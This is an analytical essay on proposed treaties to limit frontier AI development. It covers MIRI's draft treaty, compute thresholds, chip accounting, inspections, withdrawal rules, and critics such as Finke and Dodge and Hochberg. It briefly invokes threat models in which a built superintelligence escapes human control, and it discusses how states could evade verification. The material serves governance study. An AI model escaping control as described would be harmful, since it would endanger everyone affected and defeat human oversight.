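The two-member council also weakens challenge inspections. Any member can request one, and the inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council first approves the inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an accused state cannot block an inspection alone. The draft partly compensates by giving both powers all the data that inspectors collect at declared sites, which their intelligence agencies can compare with their own. But neither power could have an undeclared site in the other's territory inspected without the other's consent.

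Neither version specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a rule takes effect once every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. If only the United States and China negotiated, neither would be bound before the other, but in a larger conference any participant could delay the treaty by withholding consent.

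### Joining when one state leads

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement with a compute threshold, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke supposes that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement would already fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. This supposition does not explain why the leading state would join.

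Whether a state prefers an agreement depends partly on how it estimates its chance of finishing first and the risk of losing control. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a superintelligence that stays under control is worth 10 to the state that builds it first and 2 to its rival. One that escapes control is worth −100 to each, and an agreement not to build it is worth 4 to each. The state that is behind prefers the agreement even if it sees no danger. If the leader is sure of winning, it prefers the agreement only if it puts the chance of losing control above about 5.5 percent. If it thinks it has only a 60 percent chance of finishing first, that threshold falls to about 2.6 percent.

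Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, but argue that a lead is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone. They say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, which would be enough in the example. But governments do not act as if they believe that figure, and the version Scher and colleagues (2026) published in July still says the political will for the treaty does not exist. Daley, cited earlier on the test-ban talks, thinks a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would not join even a weaker deal that only required states to warn each other of large training runs.

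Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same asymmetry. They argue that China favours controls because it is behind, so the United States should refuse them. Their argument is sound if the main danger is that China might win the race, but it is much weaker if any winner might lose control of the AI it has built.

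MIRI imagines governments working toward the treaty in stages rather than adopting it all at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The communication line for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but it does not restrict training.

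### Chips for members, force against outsiders

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor might need a couple of years. So the treaty also has to deal with states that are far behind today.

The proposed treaty offers states that join access to chips. Only members may own large AI clusters or AI chip factories, and they may not normally sell either to outsiders. Sales of other advanced chips to outsiders need approval. These rules work like the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they would put much more pressure on outsiders because very few companies make the essential parts. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML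 is the only maker of the machines that print them. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services could make the treaty work even if some states did not join.

That seems right as long as outsiders cannot make good chips themselves. China already has a growing chip industry, so the plan depends on China joining. It also depends on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which could not easily join. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, although not an NPT member, accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest something similar for its chip factories.

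If a state or company still tries to build superintelligence, members may impose sanctions and visa bans or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that attacks must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The same measures apply to members that violate the treaty, though for lesser violations the council can require extra monitoring or make a state give up chips.

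The promise not to retaliate does not bind a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and governments disagree about whether it allows force before one occurs. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would also be hard to believe. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites ever since, so an attack meant to enforce a treaty could also end inspections, the best means of checking whether the attack had worked.

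### Twelve months' notice or four

MIRI's draft treaty lets a member leave on 12 months' notice, on the same "extraordinary events" ground as the NPT. Unlike the NPT, it requires the departing state to first hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, which would prevent an exit like North Korea's.

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months. In his scenario, an outsider acquires enough chips to match the members' limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs by the time the outsider was ready.

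MIRI chose its period to protect the remaining members from a state that leaves, while Finke chose his to let members respond to a state that never joined. A government would find Finke's treaty easier to accept but also easier to abandon. He assumes that no member can shut down another's chips, so members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that concern did not stop five states from leaving the mine ban.

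A leading state might also worry that the limits would never end. In MIRI's draft, either council member can veto a higher threshold, so China could hold the United States to the old one indefinitely. Finke examined termination rules in earlier arms and environmental treaties and found none that ended a treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He proposes a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. It might, for example, ask an expert council whether specific safety problems had been solved. That would reassure a leading state somewhat, though developers would have a strong financial interest in persuading the experts that the problems were solved.

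### Counting chips and finding data centres

Verification would start with an account much like the one the IAEA keeps for uranium:

- chips unaccounted for = chips made or bought − chips sold abroad − chips in registered facilities − chips destroyed

Owners would report their chips. Inspectors would compare the reports with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, then visit the sites, check serial numbers and install cameras to show that no chips had left.

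Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted instead of weighed, but a small gap can matter a great deal. Suppose a country has bought a million H100s, registers 960,000 and has certificates of destruction for 25,000. The other 15,000 are only 1.5 percent of the total, and some may be in clusters too small to require registration. If they were all in one hidden facility, running at half speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours.

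Inspectors and intelligence agencies would also look for undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is therefore far too low to enforce by satellite, so at that scale the treaty would rely on sales records, national police forces and people willing to report a violation.

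Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing verification on chips rather than buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. But a government that controls a chip might be able to falsify its reported location, so for now someone has to check in person.

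### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could use its chips to run an existing model for customers, which the treaty would allow, or to train a new one, which it may prohibit. Inspectors could distinguish the two by accounting for computing time. The operator would record every job its chips perform, inspectors would check the records, and the operator would then have to show that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

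For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the checked records account for 7 million of them, the other 200,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is too little to break the ban on new training, but about seven times the limit on further training of an old model.

Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the jobs and comparing the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the code. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange far more data during a large training run than when answering questions, so slower connections would make a data centre inefficient for training but still useful for answering questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

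They also argue more broadly that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who count chips in person do not need chips that report their own location. MIRI's draft goes further by requiring owners to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors cannot determine, so inspectors only have to confirm that it stays off. These measures convincingly answer the claim that verification is technically impossible, but they make the treaty more expensive and bring foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such access can stop a state from accepting a deal. MIRI's draft allows for lighter physical access to facilities that matter for national security, but a government might also hide a violation there.

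### Six approaches and their readiness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Approach | How it works | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Some versions are common | Protection against a state that controls the chips; some older chips may need replacing |
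| Network taps | Devices read data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Some could be added to existing chips | Suitable devices and reliable analysis |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements show whether the records cover all activity | Could be added to existing chips | Better analysis and jointly trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
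| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | States already do this | A way for others to confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think any one of the six approaches could verify an agreement if fully developed, and that together they would cover each other's weaknesses. But they expect states could get around the three technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most methods need years of development, although a secure device to monitor existing chips might be ready for installation in under two years.

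A treaty that took effect soon would therefore depend mainly on inspectors and informants. MIRI's draft bans retaliation against whistleblowers and has members offer them and their families asylum. Even so, an American engineer could report a secret project much more safely than a Chinese engineer could, so the methods closest to being ready would probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

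Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their qualified optimism does not extend to the much lower limits MIRI proposes.

### What a compute threshold misses

Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. A single discovery can also speed up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is roughly equal to two years of ordinary progress.

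This is why the draft also restricts research. Members would ban or monitor work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They compare the rules with a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

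Research is much harder to check than chips. Officials would interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so monitoring the main researchers looks possible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. Such work, like work on biological weapons, may not need a large facility that inspectors could find.

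A model can also gain abilities after training, through better instructions or more time to reason before answering. These methods do not change the model itself, so they do not count towards the thresholds. The draft lets its technical body test permitted models and tighten the limits for up to 30 days in an emergency, but many old models are already public and nobody can recall them.

The most serious gap is AI that does AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously good enough at AI research for everyday use to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have improved greatly since then and do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. A treaty signed now might have to require monitoring of how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues say they do not know how difficult it would be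 to monitor use.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers a milder agreement, in which the United States and China could train models of any size but would have to declare large runs and accept monitoring. He argues that even this could face difficulties, because familiar verification problems make each other worse.

The process starts with fear of spying. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power, when its equipment fails and how a laboratory organises its experiments. A government worried about this will release less information, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then call the remaining doubt unacceptable and demand more access, which increases the original fear. Better AI adds to the problem, since software that finds a violation in the records can also find secrets in them. A government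 must also consider what future software might extract from data it hands over today.

Daley suggests several ways to slow this process:

- Monitoring systems should reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected.
- Independent experts should test claims about possible cheating under agreed conditions and publish how uncertain the results are, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as fatal.
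- American and Chinese scientists should test monitoring tools together before negotiations harden. Scientists did this for two decades before the comprehensive nuclear test ban, though Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.
- Monitoring should continue during training, with an agreed response to violations, because a warning that arrives after someone has trained and copied a model comes too late.

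There is little evidence on whether such tools would work. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks, but says this research does not show that a whole system could protect secrets from a hostile state. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to break the proposed systems, because engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of them.

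His account of the loop is persuasive, but it describes only one possible outcome. The INF negotiators had the same fears, and their X-ray scanner helped to resolve them, but nobody has yet built an equally narrow test for a data centre.

### Who should inspect

As part of the Uppsala sprint, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties for *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. In two-party treaties, the parties' own officials carried out the inspections in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, international organisations did so in about 47 percent. Those organisations also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

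For AI, they propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without a government having to make an accusation. Under MIRI's rule, by contrast, the United States or China can block any challenge inspection. Automatic inspections would avoid the problem that has left the chemical convention's challenge inspections unused, but the great powers might not accept inspections they could not stop.

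The organisation would also have difficulty recruiting staff, because the companies it inspected would want to hire the same people. International weapons inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rates treaties from 0 to 100 on the Uppsala centre's scale of verification intensity. The three highest scores went to treaties between two powers, namely START I, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). Treaties covering more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, and the INF Treaty would rank lower if neutral inspectors counted for more. Still, the high scores for two-party treaties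 give some support to MIRI's decision to start with two governments. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely more on reporting than on deep access to companies' systems.

### Whether AI can be limited like a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg think the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that China would sign, cheat and use its influence to avoid punishment, as they say it has done with trade agreements, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. They also argue that AI is too general for numerical limits. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with no visible change for an inspector to find. (They say that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section that makes this second argument.)

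Countries could cheat, but the record of arms control does not show that inspections are useless. The Soviet germ-weapons programme grew under a treaty without inspectors, and the United States made its accusations over the INF Treaty after the treaty's inspections had ended. Under MIRI's draft, American inspectors would be in Chinese data centres and American intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones, so the draft does not rely on Chinese courts. Its weak point is that China could veto a search of a site it had not declared.

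Dodge and Hochberg are partly right about generality. A compute threshold cannot stop people from misusing a model that already exists, but it applies to chips and computing time, which inspectors can count whatever the model is for. Generality mainly increases what a state gives up by accepting limits. A state that gave up medium-range missiles lost one kind of weapon, while a state that stops training better models also gives up medical, scientific and commercial benefits. Governments would accept that only if they thought the danger was very large.

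Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making machines, cloud services and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the allies could keep their advantage for another five to ten years. But they also describe serious gaps in the existing controls. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through foreign cloud services. These gaps would also be a problem for MIRI's treaty, though its inspectors could look for the missing chips inside China. Export controls also leave American companies free to train whatever they like, and those companies could cause the accident that MIRI fears as easily as Chinese ones could.
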